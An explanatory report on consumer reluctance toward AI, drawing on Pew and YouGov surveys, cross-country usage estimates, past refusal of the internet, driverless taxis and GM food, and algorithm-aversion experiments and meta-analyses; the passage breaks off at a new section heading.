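Distrust could still reduce chatbot use within each age group, while something else, such as having schoolwork or an office job, makes the young use chatbots far more than the old. Suppose that in every age group, people who expect AI to be bad for society are 15 points less likely to use chatbots than everyone else. Among adults under 30, 58% of the pessimists and 73% of the others might use them, compared with 13% and 28% among those over 65. These figures are invented, but they match Pew's averages almost exactly.

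Comparisons between other groups give more support to the idea that trust matters. Asian Americans are the most positive about AI and the most likely to use chatbots, at 70%, and Pew Research Center found that this holds after accounting for gender, age, income and education. Women are about as likely as men to use chatbots, but they are more negative about AI and less likely to use chatbots daily (20%, compared with 27% of men). Perhaps distrust stops few people from trying a chatbot but keeps some from using one regularly.

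People can also think AI is bad for society and still find it useful. A student who expects AI to destroy entry-level jobs gains nothing by writing their own cover letter while rival applicants use ChatGPT. Among chatbot users in Pew's survey, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity, but only 36% enjoyed using them a great deal or a fair amount. Some workers use AI because their employers require it.

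### Differences between countries

International comparisons of AI use are much less reliable than they look. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates use from data collected by the company's own software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access. Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Records 37.1% AI Usage Rate...Fastest Growth Worldwide* reports these estimates for working-age people. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%. France had 47.8%, South Korea 37.1% and the United States, in 21st place, 31.3%.

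The American figure is just over half of what Bick and colleagues found by surveying people in the same quarter. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure covers only selected websites and apps and uses a regional average for some countries.

Even the ranking of countries depends on the method. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in early 2026, found that 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 36% in Britain, 26% in Italy and a figure in between in France. The French are therefore behind the Americans in this survey but well ahead of them in Microsoft's data. The survey covers only use at work, but it would be odd for the French to use AI so much more than Americans overall and so much less at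 work.

**South Korea.** In mid-2025, Koreans used generative AI for work at about one and a half times the American rate. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 and found that 51.8% had used it for work. In the same months, 35.1% of American workers used it, according to Bick and colleagues. A Bank of Korea official put the Korean rate at about twice the American one, according to Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work*, but that comparison used an American figure of 26.5% from late 2024.

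Even that ratio may be too high. The Korean survey counted anyone who had ever used generative AI for work, while the American one counted people who said they use it. Only 17.1% of Korean workers used it regularly for work. Surveys of the wider Korean population in 2025 found that 44.5% (DigitalToday) or 38.9% (Son, also for DigitalToday) had used generative AI. Both figures are below the American ones for that year, though the American survey leaves out children and pensioners, who use it less.

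People's attitudes to AI do not always match their use of it either. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said that products using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries, and only 29% were excited by them. Yet British workers used AI more than those in any of the other five European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that many people feel both nervous and enthusiastic, so the two may not be opposites.

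National income is a better predictor. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, measured how much each country used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, relative to its working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what would be expected from its population and South Korea's was 3.7 times, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. But rich countries also have more office jobs and better internet access. Microsoft's reasons for growth in Korea include consumer acceptance, digital infrastructure, national AI strategies and models that work better in Asian languages. When these factors change together, a ranking of countries cannot separate their effects.

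The most careful analysis of a gap in AI use between countries leaves little of it for attitudes to explain. Bick and colleagues found that differences in age, education, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 55% of the gap between American and European workers, and that adding whether employers encouraged AI use accounted for nearly all of the rest. This does not prove that encouragement causes use. Workers who already use AI may be more likely to notice their employer's encouragement, and managers in a country where people are nervous about AI may be slower to give it.

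### From search summaries to spending money

Willingness to use AI also depends on the task. The most common use in Pew Research Center's survey is reading the AI summaries at the top of search results, which requires almost no decision. Pew found that 60% of adults read these summaries and 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read AI answers without using a chatbot. Another 10% of adults were not sure whether they had ever read one of these summaries.

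| | All US adults | Chatbot users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read AI search summaries | 60% | – |
| Search for information with a chatbot | 42% | 86% |
| Use a chatbot for fun | 25% | 51% |
| Ask it for medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Get news from it | 13% | 27% |
| Ask it for emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Use it for companionship | 4% | 8% |

These figures are lower for more personal uses, but they do not closely follow the stakes. Almost as many people use chatbots for medical advice as for fun, though a wrong medical answer could do far more damage, and fewer use them for news. Some of these figures may be low because not everyone has had a medical question or wants a companion. Adults under 30, the most pessimistic age group, are again among the most willing to use chatbots, and one in five asks them for emotional support or advice.

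Users who ask a chatbot for advice still make the decision themselves, but an AI agent acts for them, so a mistake can cost money before anyone notices it. Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. The increase may reflect better models or growing trust, though most of these tasks involve code or text that users can check before using.

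The case for letting an agent spend money depends on how often it makes mistakes and how much they cost. If an agent saves a buyer 20 minutes on each purchase, and the buyer values that time at $7, an agent whose wrong bookings each waste a $300 air fare is worth using only if it gets fewer than about one booking in 43 wrong. An agent that orders groceries, where each wrong item wastes $3, can make two mistakes in every order and still be worth using. Someone who refuses to let an agent book flights may therefore be judging its performance sensibly, and refusing to let a reliable agent reorder washing powder would be better evidence of reluctance.

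There is little evidence of what people let agents buy. Asia Business Daily's *EY Korea* (2026) describes a survey of about 18,000 people in 23 countries by EY, a consultancy, in which Koreans were among the heaviest users of AI but had little experience with AI that acts on its own. They may have refused it, or they may not yet have had a good product to try. The survey also ranks India among the leading markets, although India's use of Claude is only about a quarter of what its population would suggest, so the survey's respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

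Amazon has records of real purchases, but its published figures for Alexa+ and its shopping assistant do not separate orders an agent placed from orders customers placed after asking for advice. Almost everyone could therefore still be pressing the "buy" button themselves.

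## Surveys on trust and privacy, and whether stated refusals last

In February 2026, just over half of American adults did not use chatbots, and about two-thirds of these non-users told Pew Research Center they were unlikely to start within a year. If none of them ever started, use would level off at about 66% of adults. Whether a forecaster should believe them depends on what the questions measured and on what people who gave similar answers about older technologies later did.

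### How Pew ran its survey

The 5,119 respondents belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group recruited mostly by mail from randomly chosen addresses. They took the survey in English or Spanish between February 17 and 23, all but 189 of them online, and were paid $5 to $15. Pew weighted the answers to match the adult population in age, education, race, voting, frequency of internet use and other traits. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample and 2.2 points for the 2,502 people who did not use chatbots.

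Pew's sample is better than those of most online polls, which rely on volunteers, but it still misses many people. Although 87% of the panelists invited to this survey took part, Pew puts the overall response rate at 3%, since most people ignore the first letter inviting them to join the panel or drop out later. If people who distrust technology also tend to avoid surveys, reluctance is more common than Pew found, though weighting by internet use should correct for some of this.

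### Distrust of AI companies while use was rising

Most adults (71%) think AI will make their personal information less secure. Only 3% expect it to become more secure, while 10% expect little difference and 16% are unsure.

Confidence in American companies was little higher. In the same survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in them to develop and use AI responsibly, 25% had some, and 8% had quite a bit or a great deal. Pew had found the same 59% in August 2024. In the 18 months between the surveys, the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, so roughly one adult in six started using them while trust in the companies did not change. The increase was probably larger than these figures show, because Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one.

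In 2024, Democrats and Republicans had about the same confidence in AI companies. By 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans. Yet the two parties use chatbots at nearly the same rate, 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans. This suggests that confidence in AI companies has little to do with whether people use a chatbot, although another difference between the parties, such as more office jobs among Democrats, could have offset the effect of distrust.

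That is less odd than it sounds, because questions about trust measure several things. People asked whether AI will make personal data less secure are making a prediction, while people asked about their confidence in companies are judging how those companies behave. Neither question covers what people would do themselves. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may still see no harm in asking a chatbot how long to boil an egg.

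### The reasons non-users give

Pew asked non-users how far each of five reasons explained why they did not use chatbots.

| | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
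| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

Non-users named nearly two major reasons on average, so the answers overlap. Better privacy would most easily win over people who are otherwise interested, but only 16% of non-users, or about 8% of all adults, said lack of interest played no part. A looser definition would include everyone who named privacy, but not lack of interest, as a major reason. That group is at most 40% of non-users, or about 20% of adults, and could be far smaller.

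Doubts about accuracy are judgements of performance, so correct doubts do not count as consumer reluctance. Chatbots do make mistakes, but they have improved quickly, and a person who last tried one in 2023 may be remembering a much worse product.

Survey respondents can agree with a listed reason they had never thought of, and they cannot choose one that is missing. Pew's list of reasons for not using chatbots left out cost, having nothing to use one for, and objections to what AI does to jobs or the environment. People who avoid chatbots for these reasons probably picked "not interested", which helps explain why that answer is so vague. Pew shuffled the order of the reasons so that none would gain an advantage by always coming first, but this doesn't make up for the missing ones.

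Many respondents also knew very little about chatbots. In the same survey, 13% of adults had heard nothing about them, as had 30% of those aged 65 and over. If none of that 13% used chatbots, they made up about a quarter of all non-users. Pew still asked them how much concerns about privacy and accuracy explained why they didn't use chatbots. They may have answered sincerely, but those concerns can hardly have led them to reject a product they had heard nothing about.

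### Refusing AI for some tasks and not others

Questions about particular tasks come closer to real choices. In March 2026, CBS News and YouGov gave 2,500 adults a list of tasks AI might do for them. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that people were most comfortable with AI doing dull or impersonal jobs such as proofreading and searching online. They were less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxi.

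These answers varied only slightly by age, yet adults under 30 are nearly three times as likely as those over 65 to use a chatbot. The gap in use therefore probably has more to do with need, habit and know-how than with which tasks people think are safe to hand over.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adult citizens, asked respondents whether they had used AI for each of a long list of tasks and whether they would consider it. The table shows some of the tasks.

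| | Have used AI for it | Would consider it | Would not consider it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the answer to a question | 60% | 14% | 20% |
| Get step-by-step instructions | 34% | 33% | 26% |
| Translate text | 26% | 38% | 29% |
| Get health advice | 30% | 22% | 42% |
| Get advice on a personal matter | 25% | 19% | 50% |
| Write an email to someone | 20% | 23% | 52% |
| Help with coding | 11% | 25% | 52% |
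| Talk for companionship | 14% | 14% | 69% |
| Therapy | 6% | 17% | 72% |

In one poll, between 20% and 72% of Americans said they would not use AI, depending on the task. The lowest figure, for looking up an answer, is the best guide to how many reject AI altogether, because that is about the least anyone could ask of it. In the same poll, 31% never used AI tools, so many non-users have not ruled it out.

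More people would refuse to let AI write an email than would refuse its health advice, even though a clumsy email seldom hurts anyone. Perhaps they feel that a friend deserves their own words, in which case better software would not change their minds. Or they may already find emails easy to write. It is hard to infer the reason from the share who refuse. The same share, 52%, would not consider AI for coding, and most of them presumably have no code to write.

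### Americans who said they would stay offline

In April 2000, when about half of American adults had no internet access, Pew interviewed 1,158 of those without it. *Who's Not Online* (Lenhart, 2000) reports that 32% of them said they would definitely not get access and another 25% said they probably would not. Together, these two groups made up about 28% of all adults. If both groups had stayed offline, internet use would have stopped near 72% of adults, or near 84% if only the "definitely not" group had.

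Their reasons resembled those of today's chatbot non-users. Of those offline, 54% believed the internet was dangerous, 51% did not think they were missing anything, 39% found it too expensive and 36% thought it would be confusing. People who had given up the internet had more mundane reasons. Among them, 21% no longer had a computer and 14% had changed jobs, while only 9% had found the internet dull or useless and 8% had worried about their privacy.

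Answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Pew Research Center's *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population* reports that when Pew asked non-users in April 2000 whether they wanted to go online, only 16% said yes. Yet in the survey that Lenhart describes, from the same month, 41% expected to get access. Evidently many people expected to get internet access they did not particularly want. A forecaster who counted only the people who wanted the internet would have put the ceiling on its adoption at about 58%.

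**A false ceiling in 2002.** Pew asked again in the spring of 2002, when 42% of adults were still offline, and 56% of them said they would probably or definitely never go online, almost the same proportion as before. Growth also appeared to have stopped. Pew reported that internet use had stayed between 57% and 61% since October 2001. It suggested that as many people might be dropping out as joining, that a weak economy might be discouraging families, or that adoption might have peaked. At the start of 2003, a forecaster therefore had two independent reasons to expect internet use to level off. The plateau implied a limit of about 60%, and the survey of people who said they would stay offline implied about 75%.

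Both signs were misleading. Pew's later surveys show internet use among adults passing 72% in about 2007 and reaching about 95% by 2023.

Only some of that increase came from people changing their minds. In 2002, 71% of refusers were over 50 and 41% were over 65. As older refusers died and teenagers who had grown up with the internet became adults, use would have risen even if no refuser had changed their mind.

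The fact that use passed 72% in 2007 does not prove that any refusers changed their minds. If a third of the refusers who were over 65 in 2000 had died by 2007, and the adult population had grown by 9%, the remaining refusers would have been about 22% of adults. Use could then have reached about 78% without any of them giving in.

The share of adults offline in 2023 is much better evidence. The refusers of 2002 were about 24% of adults. Suppose that by 2023 all of those who were over 65 in 2002 had died, along with a third of those who were between 50 and 65, and that the adult population had grown by a fifth. If the surviving refusers had all stayed offline, they would have made up nearly 10% of adults. But only about 5% of adults were offline for any reason, so at least about half of the survivors must have gone online. On these assumptions, around half of the original refusers had died,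 nearly a quarter or more had changed their minds, and at most about a quarter were still offline. Some of those who died had probably gone online first, which would raise the share who changed their minds.

The distinction matters for forecasts because replacing one generation with another takes decades, while people changing their minds can raise adoption within a few years.

**What made people change their minds.** In 2002, 74% of non-users had close friends or family online, and 20% lived with someone who used the internet at home. Pew called this second group "Net Evaders". Some of them had relatives send emails and look things up for them, so going online meant doing themselves what someone else in the house already did.

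The product also changed. In 2000, non-users were mostly turning down a slow dial-up connection on a desktop computer they would have had to buy and learn to use. The smartphones and video calls that later drew many people online did not exist or were very rare. Non-users could therefore have judged the internet of 2000 correctly without foreseeing what they would want in 2015.

In 2026, Pew asked people who did not use chatbots how likely they were to start in the next 12 months. 40% said "not at all likely", 27% said "not too likely", 12% were unsure, and about 20% said they were at least somewhat likely to start. That last group is about 10% of all adults. Chatbot use in Pew's surveys has been growing by about 11 percentage points a year, so if everyone in that group started, growth would continue at roughly the same pace. People may therefore be fairly good at predicting what they will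 do in the next year, even if their refusals do not last ten years.

However, the internet is a favorable example for the idea that refusals fade, because it became one of the most successful technologies in history. No one has had a reason to follow up with people who said they would never use a product that later failed.

### Driverless taxis: widespread fear and rising use

Driverless taxis are a useful second test because nobody yet knows how they will turn out. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States. For years the American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The table shows AAA's results alongside Waymo's weekly rides. The ride figures for 2023 to 2025 are those Waymo announced.

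| | Drivers afraid to ride (AAA) | Waymo rides a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2017 | 78% | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | – |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | – |
| Early 2019 | over 70% | – |
| 2022 | 55% | – |
| 2023 | 68% | about 10,000 (May) |
| 2024 | 66% | about 50,000 (May) |
| 2025 | 61% | over 200,000 (February) |
| 2026 | – | about 357,000 in California alone (September) |

The AAA figures come from *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan 2017), *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec 2018), *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal 2018), *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (Automotive Fleet 2019), *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* (Telematics Wire) and *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I and Showroom 2025). The California figure comes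 from state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026).

The share of drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles fell by only 7 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while Waymo's rides increased about twentyfold. The actual drop may be smaller, because the 2025 survey covered only 888 drivers and had a margin of error of 4.4 points (Puma, 2025, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

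Answers to the AAA question also seem to reflect recent news. Reported fear fell by 15 points during 2017, then rose by 10 within about four months, after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. People's settled willingness to ride in such a car is unlikely to change that much in a few months.

Other surveys show no lasting improvement either. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains over those years but less comfortable with driverless taxis. In late 2021, more than 60% of Americans said they would avoid riding in a driverless car (HealthDay, *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars*, 2026). In February 2026, 71% told Pew they would be uncomfortable in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable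 (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026).

Interest in using a product can rise even as opinion of it worsens. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) shows that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it.

Waymo could grow this fast amid so much fear because it needed very few customers. In a Pew survey, only 5% of adults said they ride in driverless cars. Using a larger survey of 8,567 adults from February and March, Batur and Pendyala (2026) found that about one in fourteen had taken a ride.

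Far more people are willing to ride in driverless cars than Waymo now serves. Bishop reports that 7% of adults would be extremely or very comfortable in one and another 16% somewhat comfortable, or about 60 million people in total. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, raises the possibility that Waymo now gives around 4 million rides a month. If the average customer takes two rides a month, Waymo has 2 million customers, or less than 1% of adults. Nationally, then, the other 71% could refuse for years without holding Waymo back.

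Waymo's fleet is small. Herger cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, and roughly 3,600 in all, not counting a few dozen in each of the newest cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had already signed up when Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, and that the company let them in gradually.

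Cars also seem to be scarce at busy times in the older markets. In June, Waymo (2026) announced a membership that lists "skip the line" for a car as its first benefit. It costs $29.99 a month and is available by invitation in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Members get 10% of their fares back as credit, so anyone who spends less than about $300 a month on rides is paying partly for shorter waits.

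Permits also mattered. California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023, and the company's weekly rides grew about fivefold between May 2023 and May 2024.

However, willing riders seem to be starting to run short in California. Hubbard describes a sluggish summer there before the record of 1.53 million rides in September, and Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. With at least 2,100 cars in its two main California markets, Waymo gives at most about 24 rides per car per day. Some empty driving is unavoidable, as it is for human-driven ride services, because the cars have to reach their next customer and go to charge. But the empty share should be lower if every car had customers waiting at all hours. Waymo probably runs short of cars on Friday nights but has more than it needs at quieter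 times, such as Tuesday mornings.

In Los Angeles County, it is hard to separate reluctance from lack of access. Between February and May 2026, a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents found that only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Reluctance may partly explain this, since most were also sceptical of the taxis' safety. But Waymo's service area there is a little over 310 square kilometres, about 3% of the county, so many of the non-users could not have hailed one from home.

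Among people who had already taken a driverless ride, 40% told Pew that the idea made them extremely or very comfortable, while only 5% of everyone else felt that way. But the riders chose to get in, and many must have been comfortable already, so the comparison cannot show how a frightened person would feel after a first ride.

City-level comparisons suffer less from this problem, because most residents did not choose where Waymo would operate. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that people in Waymo's cities are more likely to accept driverless vehicles, while most people elsewhere remain sceptical. But Waymo may have started in cities where people were already keen on technology, so surveys from before and after its arrival would be more convincing.

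**Refusal on any terms.** Some people say that no improvement would persuade them. *Robotaxis still not mainstream* (hi-tech.ua, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll that asked 2,081 people to imagine that driverless taxis were completely safe. Even then, 42% would refuse to use them and another 22% would rule them out entirely, compared with 53% and 26% when the question did not promise safety. On these figures, perfect safety would win over only about 15% of people. Those who still refused either object to something else, such as the loss of drivers' jobs, or did not believe the promise.

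Answers like these are hard to take literally because they vary so much between polls. In July 2025, 56% of adults said they were unlikely to try a driverless taxi if one were available, according to the Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025). *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving* (Molla, 2025) reports that a different poll a month later found about 70% would not ride in one. Some respondents also misunderstand what already exists. In a poll reported in Butler Eagle's *Americans still don't trust self-driving cars, poll shows*, 48% said they would never get into a self-driving taxi, and a fifth wrongly believed that people could already own a completely driverless car.

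Stated refusal of driverless taxis has lasted for several years, unlike most refusal of the internet. But most people who say they would refuse have never been offered a driverless taxi at a good price when they needed to get home, so for now the surveys measure how they feel about the idea.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

Refusal does sometimes last. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes, at a lower price than ordinary purée. It sold well at first, but after a public outcry over GM food in 1998 and 1999, the chains withdrew it and supermarkets across Europe removed GM ingredients from their own-brand foods. European Union law requires GM food to be labelled, and labelled products are still rare in European shops more than 25 years later.

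GM food offered buyers less than the internet did. Most of the benefit of GM crops went to farmers and seed companies, while shoppers saw much the same food as before. Shops also stocked an unmodified version on the same shelf at a similar price. A shopper who felt only slightly uneasy lost almost nothing by avoiding GM food, whereas someone who avoided the internet gave up more each year as friends, shops and banks moved online. This fits Griliches' finding with hybrid corn that doubt matters most when the gain is small. It also fits the sales of the cheap purée, which people bought while it saved them money.

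When supermarkets removed GM products, they also took the decision away from individual shoppers. People who no longer minded GM food could not buy it, and others could not be won over by trying it. Farmers in the European Union still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and many governments forbid even that. Supply and law therefore partly explain the absence of GM food, and sales cannot be used to measure how many Europeans would still refuse it. Europeans do eat meat, eggs and milk from animals fed imported GM soya, because such food needs no label and few people think about it.

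Driverless taxis share one of these features, since a taxi with a driver is a close substitute. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 adults which they would choose if cost and convenience were the same, and 78% picked the human driver and 9% the driverless car. If driverless taxis never become cheaper or better than ordinary ones, refusal could last, as it did with GM food. After a large price cut, people who still refused would be paying more for their rides.

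Films with AI-generated actors resemble GM food more closely, because a studio would keep most of the savings and viewers could easily watch something else. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 53% of people said that an AI-generated character would reduce their interest in a live-action film, 26% said it would make no difference and 6% said it would increase their interest. But only 39% thought they could tell that a character was AI-generated, so whether this reluctance changes what people watch may depend largely on whether films carry a label.

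## Experiments on trust in algorithms and the price of privacy

People who say in a survey that they would avoid a driverless taxi may expect it to be slower, more expensive or more dangerous than one with a driver. Researchers can remove those differences in an experiment by offering randomly chosen groups the same advice or product at the same price, and telling only some of them that it comes from AI. If the groups then choose differently, the reason must be the AI or what people assume about it. In privacy experiments, the product stays the same but the seller collects more data.

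Many of these studies report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers within a group). Below, a negative d means that people preferred the human. With a d of −0.2, a random person offered the AI version would be keener than a random person offered the human version about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if d were zero. With a d of −0.8, the figure would be about 29%.

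### Losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing its mistakes

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies with about 2,400 people in total. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and used facts from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same facts.

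Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model was the better choice because its forecasts were off by 22 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for people's.

Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it. In a review with the same title as the paper, *Algorithm Aversion*, Kluver reports that roughly 60–70% of people who had not seen the forecasts chose the model, compared with 20–40% of those who had. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did little to discourage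 participants from choosing that person.

The stakes were low. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model and $1.38 using their own forecasts, so the worse choice cost them about 40 cents. But the effect also appeared when the model's advantage was much larger, in a task where people ranked US states by number of airline passengers and their errors were about twice as large as the model's.

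The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) had 288 people predict school pupils' maths scores and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% did, and they changed the forecasts by less than 5 points on average. In a further study, the amount of adjustment allowed made little difference, so people seem to want some say over the result even if they hardly use it.

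Chatbots often make visible mistakes, but people may have kept using them because they can reword the question, edit the answer or ignore it. A robot that loads the dishwasher while its owner is out offers less of that control.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In other experiments, people trusted algorithms more than they trusted other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them revise their guess. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average of other people's estimates.

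The researchers measured how far each person moved from the first guess towards the advice. People moved 45% of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people (d = 0.42). Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have raised the guess by 9 pounds for the algorithm and by 6 for the people. The preference for the algorithm also appeared when participants predicted the pop charts and which strangers would find each other attractive. On average, 119 researchers who study decisions predicted the opposite result for the attraction experiment.

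The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also willing to bet on the model before they saw it make mistakes. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, which reused the airline task with 403 people, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is overconfidence, which would also make people ignore good advice from other people.

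Professionals were harder to persuade than laypeople. Seventy American national security specialists gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who received the same algorithmic advice.

### Medical advice

Medicine is a harder test of trust in algorithms because the alternative is a trained expert. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use care from AI than equally good care from a human. In one experiment, students could sign up for a real, free assessment of their stress. According to Healthcare Dive, 40% of those who expected a doctor to assess them signed up, compared with 26% of those who expected a computer.

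One reason participants were reluctant to use medical AI was that they worried it would overlook what was unusual about them. They showed no reluctance when the AI tailored its care to their condition or when a doctor checked its decisions.

Researchers then disagreed about whether better performance would overcome the resistance. Three of the experiments had asked people to choose between two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that when the AI had the better record, average answers ranged from 4.6 to 6.0, on the AI's side of the scale. People preferred the human only when the two were equally good.

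In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always refuse AI. They argued that people count AI as a drawback and weigh it against accuracy and price. When they varied provider type, accuracy and price together, provider type mattered most, accuracy came a close second and price a distant third. However, accuracy varied only between 81% and 87% and price between $20 and $60, so wider ranges might have changed the order.

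In a survey experiment on AI-assisted medical visits, accuracy mattered more than any other feature of the AI, and having a clinician present raised the likelihood of choosing the visit by 18.4%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026).

### What decides the direction

The 2025 meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* pools 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It finds that people prefer AI to a human (d = 0.27) if they think the AI is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition is missing, they prefer the human (d = −0.50). So people may welcome an algorithm that plans a delivery route but reject one that offers therapy.

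Much of that −0.50 reflects people's belief that the AI was worse at the job, rather than consumer reluctance. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pools 440 effects from 76,142 people, separates the two better. Its average is −0.21, and its detailed results, published as *Descriptive Statistics*, divide the effects by how well the AI performed. When researchers described the AI as worse than the human, the average was −0.53. When the AI and the human were equally good, it was −0.23, which is the best single estimate of reluctance in this literature. When the AI was better, it was −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

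Aversion has also shrunk over time:

| Years of publication | Judgements of ability | Feelings | Behaviour | All effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – | −0.47 |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| 2020–2023 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.12 |

By the early 2020s, participants on average considered AI as competent as a human, but still liked it slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it. The newest studies date from 2023, so few can have tested chatbots, let alone the models of 2026. The products and questions also changed over the period, which may explain some of the decline.

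People seem to resist AI more when it has more independence. Effects averaged −0.28 for AI that acted largely by itself and −0.05 for AI with a limited role. This fits the finding that giving people a little control restores their willingness to use a model, and it suggests that AI agents and home robots will meet more resistance than chatbots.

The meta-analyses disagree about robots. *Not all AI is created equal* finds the strongest aversion to them, at −0.83, while *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that people prefer AI more strongly when it is a physical robot than when it is software. The −0.83 comes from only 13 effects, and the two reviews used different studies and definitions, so neither is a good basis for predicting who will want a robot that folds laundry.

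Results also vary widely around the averages. The first review's results imply that a new experiment could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided when they had to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it, but many did not.

### Field experiments with real customers

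Only 21 of the 440 effects in *Not all AI is created equal* come from field settings, and only 67 measure what people did instead of what they said. The field effects average −0.25, close to the −0.21 in other settings. According to the paper's abstract, effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons for field settings, real incentives and actual behaviour are all too imprecise to confirm this.

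The best-known field experiment with real purchases found a far larger effect. Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company. A chatbot sold as many loans as skilled staff did when customers did not know what it was, but purchases fell by about 80% when it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot.

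These customers had not asked for a call and lost nothing by hanging up, unlike someone who opens a chatbot to solve a problem. So the experiment is good evidence that people resist AI that approaches them to sell something, but weaker evidence about how they respond to AI they seek out.

### The word "AI" on a product

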